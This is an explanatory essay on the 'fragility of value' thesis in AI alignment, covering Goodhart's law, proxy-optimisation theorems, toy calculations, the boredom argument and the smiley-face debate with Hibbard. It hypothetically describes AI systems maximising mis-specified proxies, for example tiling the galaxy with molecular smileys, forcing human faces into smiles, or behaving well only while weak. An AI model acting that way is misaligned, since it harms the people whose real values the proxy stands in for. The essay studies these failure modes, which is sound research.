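# The fragility of value: how much is lost when a learned concept of the good is slightly wrong

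## What it means for value to be fragile near a boundary

In the literature on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the fragility of value is the thesis that a future shaped by values close but not identical to human values could be worth almost nothing by human standards. The thesis takes its name from *Value is Fragile* (2009), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals would hold almost nothing of worth. If he is right, a powerful AI system is dangerous even when its makers have come very close to giving it the goals they intended. Critics accept that learned values will be somewhat wrong but dispute how much value would be lost as a result.

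A *value function* is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Nobody can write down the true one for human life, so people and machines use a *proxy*, a score or learned concept that resembles the true value function and stands in for it. Suppose a child has learned from a parent which berries are good to eat. A berry is good if it is nourishing and not poisonous, but the child's proxy may be "red, soft, grows on a bush like ours". The child has also learned a *concept boundary*, a line between what counts as an edible berry and what does not, and this line may run slightly to one side of the true one. The *gap* is the set of berries that the child accepts and a botanist would reject.

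A berry in the gap between the learned concept and the true one may be a little unripe, which makes it sour but leaves most of its value as food. This is *graceful degradation*, in which value declines in proportion to the size of the error. But the berry may instead be a poisonous look-alike that differs from the good kind only in some detail of the leaf. Then a small error in the concept can lead someone to eat poison.

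How the child chooses also matters. Taking a handful from the bushes at home is *sampling*, which means producing a typical instance of what one has learned. Searching the whole forest for the reddest, softest berry is *maximising*, which means looking for the instance that scores highest on what one has learned. The two can give very different results from the same concept. An image generator samples when asked for a human face, which is one reason critics and defenders of the fragility thesis draw different lessons from the good faces such programs produce.

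### Three claims that share a word

Writers use "fragile" for at least three different claims, and an argument for one of them often does little for the others.

The *deletion claim* concerns the loss of a whole component of value. *Value is Fragile* gives the example of a mind that has nearly all of human value except the dislike of repetition. Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several components of human value would empty the future of worth, though he adds that this is not true of every component. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines the thesis as the claim that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. It compares this to dialing a friend's phone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller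 to someone 90% similar to the friend.

One way to make sense of the deletion claim is to suppose that goods multiply. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) treat the value of a future as the product of independent factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores zero on any factor has zero value, however well it does on the others. If there are five factors and each score is drawn uniformly at random, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and one at the 75th percentile reaches only about 0.034. This model illustrates the claim more than it supports it, since whether goods multiply is what is in dispute. If the five goods were added with equal weights instead, a future that lacked one of them entirely could still keep four fifths of its value.

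In the same model, small errors can destroy nearly as much value as a deletion, but only if there are many of them. The deletion claim therefore does not settle how much is lost when an error is small. A 5% shortfall on one factor reduces the total by 5%. The same shortfall on all five factors reduces it by 23%, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe. With a hundred factors, each 5% short, less than 1% of the value remains.

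The bolder *small-error claim* is that a slight mistake anywhere in a value function ruins the outcome under strong enough optimisation. In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that the 2009 examples are rather special kinds of slight difference, a point he credits to Katja Grace, a critic of the thesis. He adds that Yudkowsky does at times generalise beyond them. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that as one mutates it, the value the corresponding AI creates "falls off rapidly".

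Whether a small error in a value function causes a large loss depends on how the error is measured. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note, gives the extreme example of putting a minus sign in front of a value function, which changes the description by about one bit and yields the worst possible outcome. The note then says that this is clearly not the general rule and that small changes usually have small effects. *On the fragility of values*, a forum post, reaches a similar view with a different argument. It supposes that a machine maximises the sum of the true value function U and an unrelated value W that can vary by only one unit. The machine will never give up more than one unit of U, because W cannot make up for a larger loss. If one unit is small on the scale of U, the resulting world is good. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled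 them out in full, but fragile while they are being defined.

The forum post's reasoning generalises. If a proxy differs from the true value by at most ε at every state, then maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value, however hard the search. The state with the highest proxy score scores at least as high as the truly best state, and the proxy overrates the first and underrates the second by at most ε each. A slight error can therefore ruin a maximised outcome only if it is very large at some state and slight in some other sense, such as being short to write down, small on average, or confined to a few states.

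The remaining claim, the *boundary claim*, is that things just outside a value-laden concept have already lost most of their value. An agreement that a person gives under a veiled threat has nearly every outward feature of consent, including the words and the signature, but is worth very little as consent. By contrast, a room one degree below someone's cutoff for "comfortably warm" is nearly as good as a room at the cutoff. If many of the concepts that people care about most lose value as steeply at their boundaries as consent does, a learner can place a boundary almost correctly, miss no component of value, and still be badly wrong about the worth of things between the learned boundary and the true one. The 2ε argument requires a large error of value like this before any catastrophe can follow.

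Moorhouse and MacAskill define "lost most of its value" in terms of gambles. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if an even chance of the near-best future or near-term extinction is better than having the other future for certain. This standard is demanding, because someone who says that a world just outside "a good life" has lost more than half its value is saying that a coin toss between a near-best future and extinction would be better than that world.

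### Slightly different values, strongly pursued

Carlsmith states the thesis for any pair of agents, human or artificial. If their values differ slightly, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, have little value by the other's standards. So if an AI system's ideal future is nearly worthless to humans, an ideal human future may also be nearly worthless to the AI system.

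The condition that values be pursued intensely matters most when the two sets of values are close. Moderate pursuit of either then leads to much the same acts, and it takes intense pursuit to make those acts diverge. By contrast, a machine designed only to make paperclips leaves out nearly everything humans value even if it pursues that goal mildly, because paperclips were never close to human values.

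Carlsmith treats it as a separate question whether people who begin with different desires and convictions would reach the same values after enough reflection. That question is about how much people's values will differ, whereas fragility is about how much is lost for a given difference. Any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other. People with a wide range of starting points might converge on the same values, even if a slight difference would have made their futures worthless to each other. Or reflection might leave people with permanently different values but little lost as a result.

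The size of the target is also separate from the chance of hitting it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes near to the best by its lights, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. They argue that most plausible views are fussy. *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay from the same research organisation, Forethought, points out that this does not imply a good future is unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. A narrow target is a problem when people pursue a mistaken concept of the good or do not pursue the good at all.

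### Goodhart's law and the extremes

Most accounts attribute the divergence between similar values to a form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) turns this observation into definitions. It represents the true goal and the proxy as functions, G and M, that each assign a number to every state of a system. A regulator who cannot act directly on G instead sets a threshold c and permits only states where M is at least c. Raising c increases the *optimisation pressure*, which moves outcomes away from ordinary states and towards high values of M. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure destroys the statistical relationship between M and G that made the proxy useful.

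Two of the paper's four variants of Goodhart's law require only selection. The other two arise when an intervention changes the causes that linked the proxy to the goal, or when a second agent exploits the proxy. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for high M also selects for lucky noise. G is then predictably lower than M, but if the noise is well behaved, a higher score still indicates a better state on average. In *extremal Goodhart*, a proxy that tracks the true value in ordinary cases stops tracking it in extreme ones. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball across the ordinary range of players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

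Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways for this to happen. Under *model insufficiency*, the learner has fitted too simple a rule to a limited range of cases, as when a straight line approximates a gentle curve. The terms the rule leaves out are negligible within that range and grow as selection moves away from it, so there may be some warning. Under a *change in regime*, the relationship itself differs beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit, so that readings at the top of the scale no longer match the damage outside. A poisonous look-alike is a change in regime, and the child's experience of good berries, however extensive, contains no sign of it.

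How badly selection goes wrong also depends on how often large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, particularly its tail, which describes rare and very large discrepancies. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, because if the measure greatly overrates a few states, a search for the highest score will tend to find them ahead of the good ones.

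Carlsmith sketches how an argument for fragility might go from here. Within a restricted range of options, a slightly wrong value function correlates with the true one. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where the correlation breaks down and a maximal score on the wrong function carries no information about true value. We should then expect the result to have about as much true value as a state picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth close to nothing. Carlsmith does not regard this as conclusive, and he says that anyone who relies on the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument also explains why sampling seems so much safer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and that optimising too hard takes a system outside the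 typical range.

Optimisers range continuously from sampling to maximising. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimiser by a number that measures its power. At zero power, the probability of each state is unchanged. As the power grows without limit, all the probability gathers on states where the target function is close to its highest value.

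### A toy example

An invented example shows how much these distinctions matter. Suppose each state is a number. The truly good states run from 0 to 1, and each is worth 1. A system has learned the concept slightly wrong and accepts everything from 0 to 1.02. The gap is the region between 1 and 1.02.

Suppose first that value drops to zero at the boundary, and that two systems have the same learned concept. One samples uniformly from what it accepts, so it lands in the gap about 2% of the time and loses about 2% of the value. The other is a maximiser that picks the largest x it accepts, which is 1.02, and loses all the value.

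As an intermediate option, a system can draw several samples and keep the largest. The chance that the one it keeps lies in the gap is 1 − (1/1.02)ⁿ for n draws, which is 18% for ten draws, 50% for thirty-five and 86% for a hundred. Moderate selection is therefore enough to turn a negligible error into a serious one.

If value instead declines in a straight line from 1 at the boundary to zero at 1.5, the maximiser still goes to 1.02, as far into the gap as it can get, but it loses only 4%. Few people would notice that loss. The concept and the search are the same as before, so the loss is no longer total only because value falls more gradually past the boundary.

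But most things that people value, such as lives, texts and images, vary in many respects at once, so one dimension is a poor model of them. Suppose instead that the good states fill a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, and that the learned concept is a ball of radius 1.02 with the same centre. The volume of a ball grows with the radius raised to the power of the dimension, so the true ball takes up only (1/1.02)¹⁰⁰ of the learned one, or about 14%. If value drops to zero at radius 1, a state sampled uniformly from the learned ball has no value about 86% of the time, even without any search.

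The hundred draws also gave 86%, because a random point's distance from the centre of a 100-dimensional ball has exactly the same distribution as the largest of 100 uniform draws from a line. High dimension therefore pushes ordinary samples outwards, as selection does.

| How the system chooses | Loss if value drops to zero at the boundary | Loss if value declines to zero over a further 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
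| Uniform sampling, one dimension | 2% | 0.04% |
| Largest of 100 draws, one dimension | 86% | 2.3% |
| Largest x accepted, one dimension | 100% | 4% |
| Uniform sampling, 100 dimensions | 86% | 2.3% |

In many dimensions, then, sampling avoids a steep fall in value only if it stays near the training examples, which lie inside the true ball. If the training examples fill that ball evenly, their median distance from the centre is 0.993. From an example at that distance, a step of length 0.03 in a random direction leaves the ball less than one time in fifty, because nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to the radius. A step straight outwards leaves it after 0.007. A generator that varies its examples slightly at random can therefore do well with a learned concept that would fail if the examples were moved a much smaller distance straight outwards.

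In any real case, the loss depends on three things. The first is the size of the error, which can be measured by how far the boundary is misplaced, the share of accepted states that lie in the gap, or the worst mistake about value at any one state. The second is how steeply value falls in the gap. The third is what pushes outcomes into the gap, which may be a search for high scores, selection among many candidates, or just the number of ways in which things can vary. In the toy example, the radius is wrong by 2% throughout, but the loss ranges from 0.04% to 100%.

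## A future that leaves out boredom

Yudkowsky wrote *Value is Fragile* near the end of a long series of blog posts and estimated that a full defence of its conclusion would draw on three quarters of them. The essay itself therefore contains little argument and relies mainly on three imagined minds, each of which has nearly all of human value but lacks one thing.

He expects a future cut off from human values to be dull and pointless. Strangeness doesn't worry him. He would be content with a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and purposes no human could understand, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go well.

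### Three minds with one value missing

A mind without boredom has no desire to avoid repetition. It finds the best experience it can produce, judged by everything else humans value, and replays it until the end of time everywhere it can reach. The experience may be wonderful to have once, but the future is bad because every moment is a copy of the last. A value function that scores each moment separately and adds up the scores would miss this, even if it scored every moment correctly.

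Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that knows which feelings humans most enjoy but not that those feelings ought to be about something real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, without having done either. Philosophers know this situation from Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a device that gives its user any experience on request. Yudkowsky adds that the future would be good if the same mind pursued the feelings together with the things they are about.

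The remaining mind values everything that humans value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits that he does not quite know whether such a mind is possible.

All three examples rely on ethical judgements that some people reject. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, will see little wrong with endlessly repeated bliss. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), an essay Yudkowsky published earlier the same month, one reader wrote that once we have met our obligations to prevent suffering, there is no reason not to turn ourselves into "orgasmium", matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. The examples have force for someone who thinks that novelty, contact with reality and consciousness all matter, and that no amount of the other goods makes up for losing one of them.

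Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind without boredom would not choose to add it, because a mind judges any change to its values by the values it already has. Such a mind can predict that boredom would lead to fewer replays of the best experience, which by its own standards is a reason to reject the change, even if it knows that humans would object. Once every system with power over the future has lost the value, none of them will work to restore it.

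### Which losses are fatal

"Not every single blow will shatter all value", Yudkowsky writes, but he gives no general test for telling which losses would. *In Praise of Boredom* offers a short list of sympathy, boredom and consciousness, though Yudkowsky calls the attempt to make one a fool's errand. He expects that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future. He also says that if an alien species had evolved just these few, humans might want to be friends with it. That makes the thesis milder than its reputation, because it implies that many other human values could be different without ruining the future.

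The telephone comparison, which the Alignment Forum's reference entry repeats, comes from a short list of theses about advanced AI that Yudkowsky published in 2013, not from the 2009 essay. He uses his own phone number to argue that getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value.

The comparison is stronger than the essay's thesis, because every digit of a telephone number is indispensable and Yudkowsky says that only some components of value are. It also works only because telephone companies assign numbers without regard to who resembles whom. With a street address, a visitor who has the wrong house number still ends up a few doors away, though one who has the wrong town ends up nowhere near. Human values might resemble either system, or each in some respects. The comparison makes the thesis memorable but gives no reason to believe it.

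### How far boredom can differ

Some kinds of repetition bore people and others don't. Nobody minds that the laws of physics are the same every day, and few people tire of breathing. But playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time would be a bad life, and slightly changing the colour of the pixels each time would not make it better.

*In Praise of Boredom* proposes a rough rule for which activities need novelty. Some activities, such as breathing, are so basic that one cannot avoid repeating them, and they support everything else. It would be a mistake to become bored with these, or with activities so general that they leave room for endless variety, such as thinking or caring about conscious beings. Novelty matters for the activities between these levels. An activity is novel, roughly, if one can learn something from it that earlier insights do not cover.

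The essay then describes aliens who feel boredom but have a narrower idea than humans do of what counts as the same thing. To them, a game with pixels of another shade is a new game. They value novelty, so the value is slightly different rather than missing, but by human standards most of their civilisation still does the same thing over and over. This small difference allows a huge amount of repetition. An ordinary screen can show about 16.7 million colours, so by changing a single pixel these aliens could play one level about 16.7 million times without, in their view, repeating themselves.

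Yudkowsky also considers aliens who are more easily bored than humans. They might look at one day in the life of one person and never bother with the rest of us. But if the two kinds of boredom are similar enough, he expects each civilisation to find the other worth visiting. He therefore allows for some error even in a component he considers indispensable, but he does not say how much.

People already differ in how much they mind repetition. A commenter on the essay asked whether it described human boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another pointed to players who enjoy thousands of rounds of Mario Kart. A third replied that such lives still vary a good deal from year to year, and that nearly everyone would find a truly static one unbearable. If the third commenter is right, these examples show that the boundary between tolerable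 and boring repetition is blurred, but they don't show that people could do without novelty altogether.

### Whether a capable agent would get bored anyway

Some critics argue that designers don't need to build boredom into a machine. An agent that repeats the first method it finds will miss better ones, so any agent competent enough to build spaceships must also explore. On this view, a machine that mines gold would keep digging indefinitely, but it would drop a line of research that had stopped producing useful results. Boredom would then arise in many kinds of machines as a means to their other goals.

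Yudkowsky replies that efficient exploration declines over time. *In Praise of Boredom* describes how a machine whose only goal was paperclips would divide its effort between exploring new methods and exploiting known ones. At first it would search hard for better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As the search yielded less, it would shift its effort to production, and from then on it would use the best known method over and over. If the goal were exciting experiences instead, the result would be a civilisation that forever replays the best level of the best game it ever found.

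A small model shows how little exploration this can involve. Suppose an agent has T days. On each of the first n days it tries a new activity, whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1, and gets nothing from the trial itself. It then repeats the best activity it found for the remaining days. The best of n trials has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so the agent expects a total of (T − n) × n/(n + 1). This total is highest when n is slightly below the square root of T, so the share of days spent on new activities shrinks as T grows. With 100 days, the agent should explore for nine. With a million days, it should explore for about a thousand and then repeat a single activity for the other 999,000.

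Critics can fairly answer that this depends on diminishing returns. If activities vary so widely that the best of n trials improves in proportion to the square root of n, the same agent should explore for a third of its time, however long it has. It still spends the other two thirds on one activity. A changing world would also keep the agent exploring, because its best method would go out of date. But in both cases the agent explores only when it expects exploring to improve its results, and the novelty it produces need not be anything a person would enjoy.

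The same dispute came up in a 2011 discussion of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. One reader insisted that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom while most of their search space is unexplored. Another asked whether that was like saying they experience hunger whenever they need to eat to live. The first reader overlooked the difference between exploring as a means and wanting novelty for its own sake. Evolution probably gave humans boredom because it made them explore, but they now want novelty in itself, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. An agent that explores only as a means has no reason to continue once exploring stops helping. Yudkowsky has rated the chance that an evolved alien species shares the human taste for novelty as "medium", and the chance that a self-improving paperclip maximiser does as "low".

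The reply depends on the system being a maximiser. A system that samples from human lives as people live them would produce varied days even if nothing in it represented boredom, because most of those lives are varied.

### What happens to goods that a proxy leaves out

Yudkowsky's examples illustrate how a missing value could ruin the future but do not show that it would. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result of this kind in a simple model.

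In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers called *attributes*, each measuring something a person cares about. The person's utility, which represents the true value function, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Because resources are limited, a cost function also rises with every attribute, and only states whose cost is within a set limit are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. Because the person cannot list everything that matters, the machine receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes. The machine then changes the world step by step to make the proxy as high as possible.

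The basic theorem is that if this process settles on a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose the proxy omits novelty, and novelty is still above its floor when the process settles. The machine could reduce novelty slightly without lowering its score, then raise its score by using the freed resources for an attribute that the proxy includes. So the process had not reached the highest score. This argument holds even if the proxy doesn't penalize novelty, because novelty uses resources that could raise the score elsewhere.

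An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. For the stronger conclusion that the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, they need two conditions:

- **Compactness.** For every level of utility, the affordable states that reach that level form a compact set. Loosely, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worse than that level.
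- **A low floor.** At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for things to become very bad before it reaches its minimum.

If compactness holds, then for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy reduces the person's utility to that level or below. This is true for every proxy with missing attributes and every method of optimisation. If compactness fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one such proxy. Compactness holds, for instance, when utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, increasing any attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

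The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers put only those in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose. Anyone who checked the system early would see the proxy and utility rising together.

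How far utility falls depends on how low each attribute can go. The best outcome in this example has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy's optimum has about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, a serious but partial loss of 29%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the machine must leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are, and the proxy correctly measures the value of the others at those fixed levels, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The person can also keep replacing the proxy with one based on whatever matters most at the time. This leads to steady improvement if the machine does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person can respond.

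### Whether one good can make up for another

The same theorem can describe a catastrophe or a modest loss, depending on the form of the value function. Suppose a society has 9 units of resources to divide among pleasure, knowledge and novelty, and each must get at least 0.01 units. Each starts with 2 units, leaving 3 unused. A machine then takes over with a proxy value function that has the right form but omits novelty. It cuts novelty to 0.01 units and splits the other 8.99 equally between pleasure and knowledge.

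Suppose first that true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. The best outcome, 3 units of each, scores 3.30, the start scores 2.08, and the proxy's optimum scores about −1.60. Zero has no special meaning on a logarithmic scale, so the size of the fall matters, and the society ends up much worse off than if the machine had done nothing. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the amounts, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of a good future. The product is 27 at best, 8 at the start and 0.2 at the proxy's optimum.

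If true value is instead the sum of the square roots, the best outcome scores 5.20 and the proxy's optimum scores 4.34, about 84% of the best. The society started at 4.24, so the machine has left it slightly better off despite removing almost all of its novelty.

With logarithms, each halving of novelty removes the same amount of value, so the loss has no limit as novelty approaches zero. Lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 would remove another 4.6 points. With square roots, lowering it all the way to zero would remove only about 0.1, because the last 0.01 units of novelty contribute no more than that. The stronger theorem does not guarantee catastrophe in the square-root case, because novelty cannot go below zero and even zero novelty does little damage. In his boredom example, Yudkowsky in effect assumes that novelty behaves as it does in the logarithmic case. Whether it does is a question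 about what is good, so the theorem cannot settle it.

Undercounting novelty does much less harm than omitting it. If the proxy gives novelty half its proper weight, the outcome scores 3.15 with logarithms and keeps 96% of the best score with square roots. Even at a tenth of the proper weight, the logarithmic score is 2.06, about the same as at the start. At least in this example, these results support Katja Grace's objection that deleting a value is not a small error.

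In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. In his example, the true value is the sum of two attributes, happiness and beauty. Neither can go below zero, and 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty can be at most 20. Compactness holds in this case, and a machine that maximises happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25. If the world began with 3 of each, the machine has done harm, but if it began with 2 of each, the machine has improved things, because beauty could not fall below zero. Compactness is therefore too weak to guarantee a loss. It is also too strong, since it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, and a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

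Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best state has some omitted attribute above its floor, which implies that the proxy's optimum falls short of the best. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. It implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. Neth illustrates *Actual Balance* with an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but if significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

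In the novelty example, Minimal Balance holds in both versions, since the best outcome always includes 3 units of novelty. Actual Balance holds with logarithms but fails with square roots, where the society ends up slightly better off. But Actual Balance only lets us predict a loss, which may be small. If the society had started with 2.5 units of each good, the condition would hold with square roots too, and the machine would reduce the society's value by about 8.5%.

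### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth also points out that a proxy can be wrong without omitting anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what he calls *subset proxies*, which depend on only some of the attributes that matter. A proxy might instead include every attribute but combine them in a simpler formula. For example, someone who knows that two goods matter, but not how much each matters, might add them up without weights.

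Cross and colleagues study this case using a *tradeoff proxy*, a value function that rises with every attribute humans care about, as the true one does, but may trade one attribute for another at different rates. They prove in Theorem 6.1 that, if the possible states are bounded, a tradeoff proxy can drive true value down to a given level exactly when the *Pareto frontier*, the set of possible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls, contains a point with that much true value or less. So there is always a tradeoff proxy that leads to the worst point on the frontier.

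The proof constructs a proxy that scores highest at the bad point. This works because no possible state is at least as good as that point on every attribute and better on one, so a surface of equal proxy score can touch the set of possible states only at that point. A machine that maximises this proxy will end up there.

In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It aims for a high number of meals served and high customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Expensive ingredients mean fewer but better meals. Every efficient way of spending the budget lies on the frontier, including the one that maximizes the number of meals and gives up customer satisfaction completely. Some proxy that increases with both meals and satisfaction is highest at exactly that point.

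Such a case can arise from a plausible proxy. In the novelty example, suppose the machine maximises the plain sum of pleasure, knowledge and novelty, with a 1% bonus for pleasure. This proxy includes every good and weights them almost equally. But a unit of pleasure always scores slightly more than a unit of anything else, so the machine puts 8.98 units into pleasure and leaves the other goods at their floors. If true value is the sum of logarithms, this outcome scores −7.02, which is the lowest on the frontier and much worse than omitting novelty altogether.

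| What the machine maximises | Value with logarithms | Share of the best with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 3.30 | 100% |
| Proxy with novelty at half weight | 3.15 | 96% |
| Nothing (2 units of each good) | 2.08 | 82% |
| Proxy without novelty | −1.60 | 84% |
| Plain sum with a 1% bonus for pleasure | −7.02 | 62% |

The plain sum treats the goods as interchangeable, but the sum of their logarithms does not. A learner could therefore have a complete list of human values, with weights that are nearly correct when the goods are evenly balanced, and still lose most of what matters by assuming that more of one good can always replace another.

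A tradeoff proxy rules out some outcomes. Because it rises with every attribute, its optimum always lies on the frontier, so the machine never gives up some of one good without getting more of another. In the novelty example, the worst possible state leaves all three goods at their floors and scores −13.82, and no tradeoff proxy leads there. A tradeoff proxy can reach the worst possible state only if that state lies on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that this requires an unusual set of possible states, such as a tilted rhombus with a corner that is neither better nor worse on every count than any other point. They stress that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that their model does not measure how often training would produce one.

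*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy adds a small reward where none belongs, rather than omitting anything. A machine can pursue a terminal goal, which is worth M each time it gets there, or stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step on the way. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal. After each visit to the terminal goal, the machine must stay for a very long time in an ordinary state that gives no reward. If that takes 1,000 steps, repeated visits yield about M/1,000 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields M/20 per step, fifty times as much. A machine that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal and never reaches the terminal one.

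## Concepts learned from examples: smiles and burritos

So far, each proxy has been a formula that someone could write down. Machine learning usually starts from labelled examples instead. People show a system examples and non-examples of a concept, and it finds a rule that separates them. Nobody chooses the concept's boundary directly, so the system's makers may not know where it is.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed giving machines their values in this way in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them, and wanted machines to love humans instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the finished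 recogniser into more complex machines as their innate emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had produced it.

Yudkowsky objected that microscopic molecular smiley faces might also satisfy the learned concept, and that a superintelligent machine could then fill the galaxy with them. He made this objection in a book chapter he circulated in 2006 and explained his reasoning in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*.

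### Many boundaries fit the same examples

Suppose a teacher trains a machine by labeling three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. A rule that accepts only smiles on human faces fits all of these labels, and so does a rule that accepts anything shaped like a smile, whatever its size. Only the second rule accepts molecular smileys, but the training set doesn't contain any, so checking the machine against the labels can't show which rule it has learned.

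Yudkowsky points out how many such rules there are. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and every way of dividing them into accepted and rejected is a possible concept. An image of three pixels by three has only 512 possible versions. If a teacher labels 500 of them, 4,096 concepts still fit every label, and exactly half of those concepts accept any given one of the 12 remaining images. The labels alone therefore give no information about an unlabelled image. To classify new images, the learner must rely on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some rules over others, such as simple rules over complicated ones.

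Testing the system on fresh examples helps only if they resemble the situations where people will use it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an old story that he admits may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test photographs had the same difference in weather, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

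Nobody makes molecular smileys, so a system that only sorts photographs will never come across one, but a system that produces smiles can make them. For a maximiser, this is an effective way to raise its score, because each smiley takes few resources. If a molecular smiley contains a million carbon atoms, the matter in one 70-kilogram person would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²¹ of them. If the learned concept gives each one only a billionth of the score of a real smile, and the machine adds up the scores, the smileys score over a trillion times more than the person's smile. The concept is almost right about each smiley, but the errors add up to an enormous error about a galaxy full of them, and a catastrophe requires a large error of this kind, about a whole state of the world.

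Yudkowsky expects such a machine to behave well while it is weak, because it can then get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. He also thinks a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough. A powerful machine could force real human faces into permanent smiles, which would count as smiles under any definition based only on the face. The machine would then have the right concept of a smile, and the mistake would be using smiles as a proxy for happiness.

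### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard had replied to the 2006 chapter by email. He argued that people who can build a superintelligence will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures of smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation of his idea, and pointed out that he had never proposed the kind of network in the tank story.

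In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that telling two things apart is much easier than deciding which of them belongs in a category. Any program can tell a molecular smiley from a human face by comparing their pixels, but whether the smiley counts as a smile depends on why someone wants to know. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint, while someone counting happy people would leave her out. A classifier's high accuracy on ordinary faces is no evidence that it will classify the smiley or the painting as intended.

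Hibbard's position is stronger today than it was in 2006, because a system that learns from a large body of human writing has far more evidence than a few labelled faces. That writing can include Yudkowsky's essay, which gives the right answer about molecular smileys. One commenter on the essay argued that a machine too stupid to distinguish smileys from happy people would fail in many other ways long before it could tile the universe with anything. This is a good reply to the claim that a capable machine could not understand the difference, but a machine could understand a value without being motivated by it. The reply is also weaker for strange cases that nobody has written about.

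In his original column, Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since that might reward the machine for letting unhappy people die. The exchange left this warning out. He suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. A machine that cared about particular people in this way would have no reason to trade them for more smileys, though its designers would still need to teach it who those people are.

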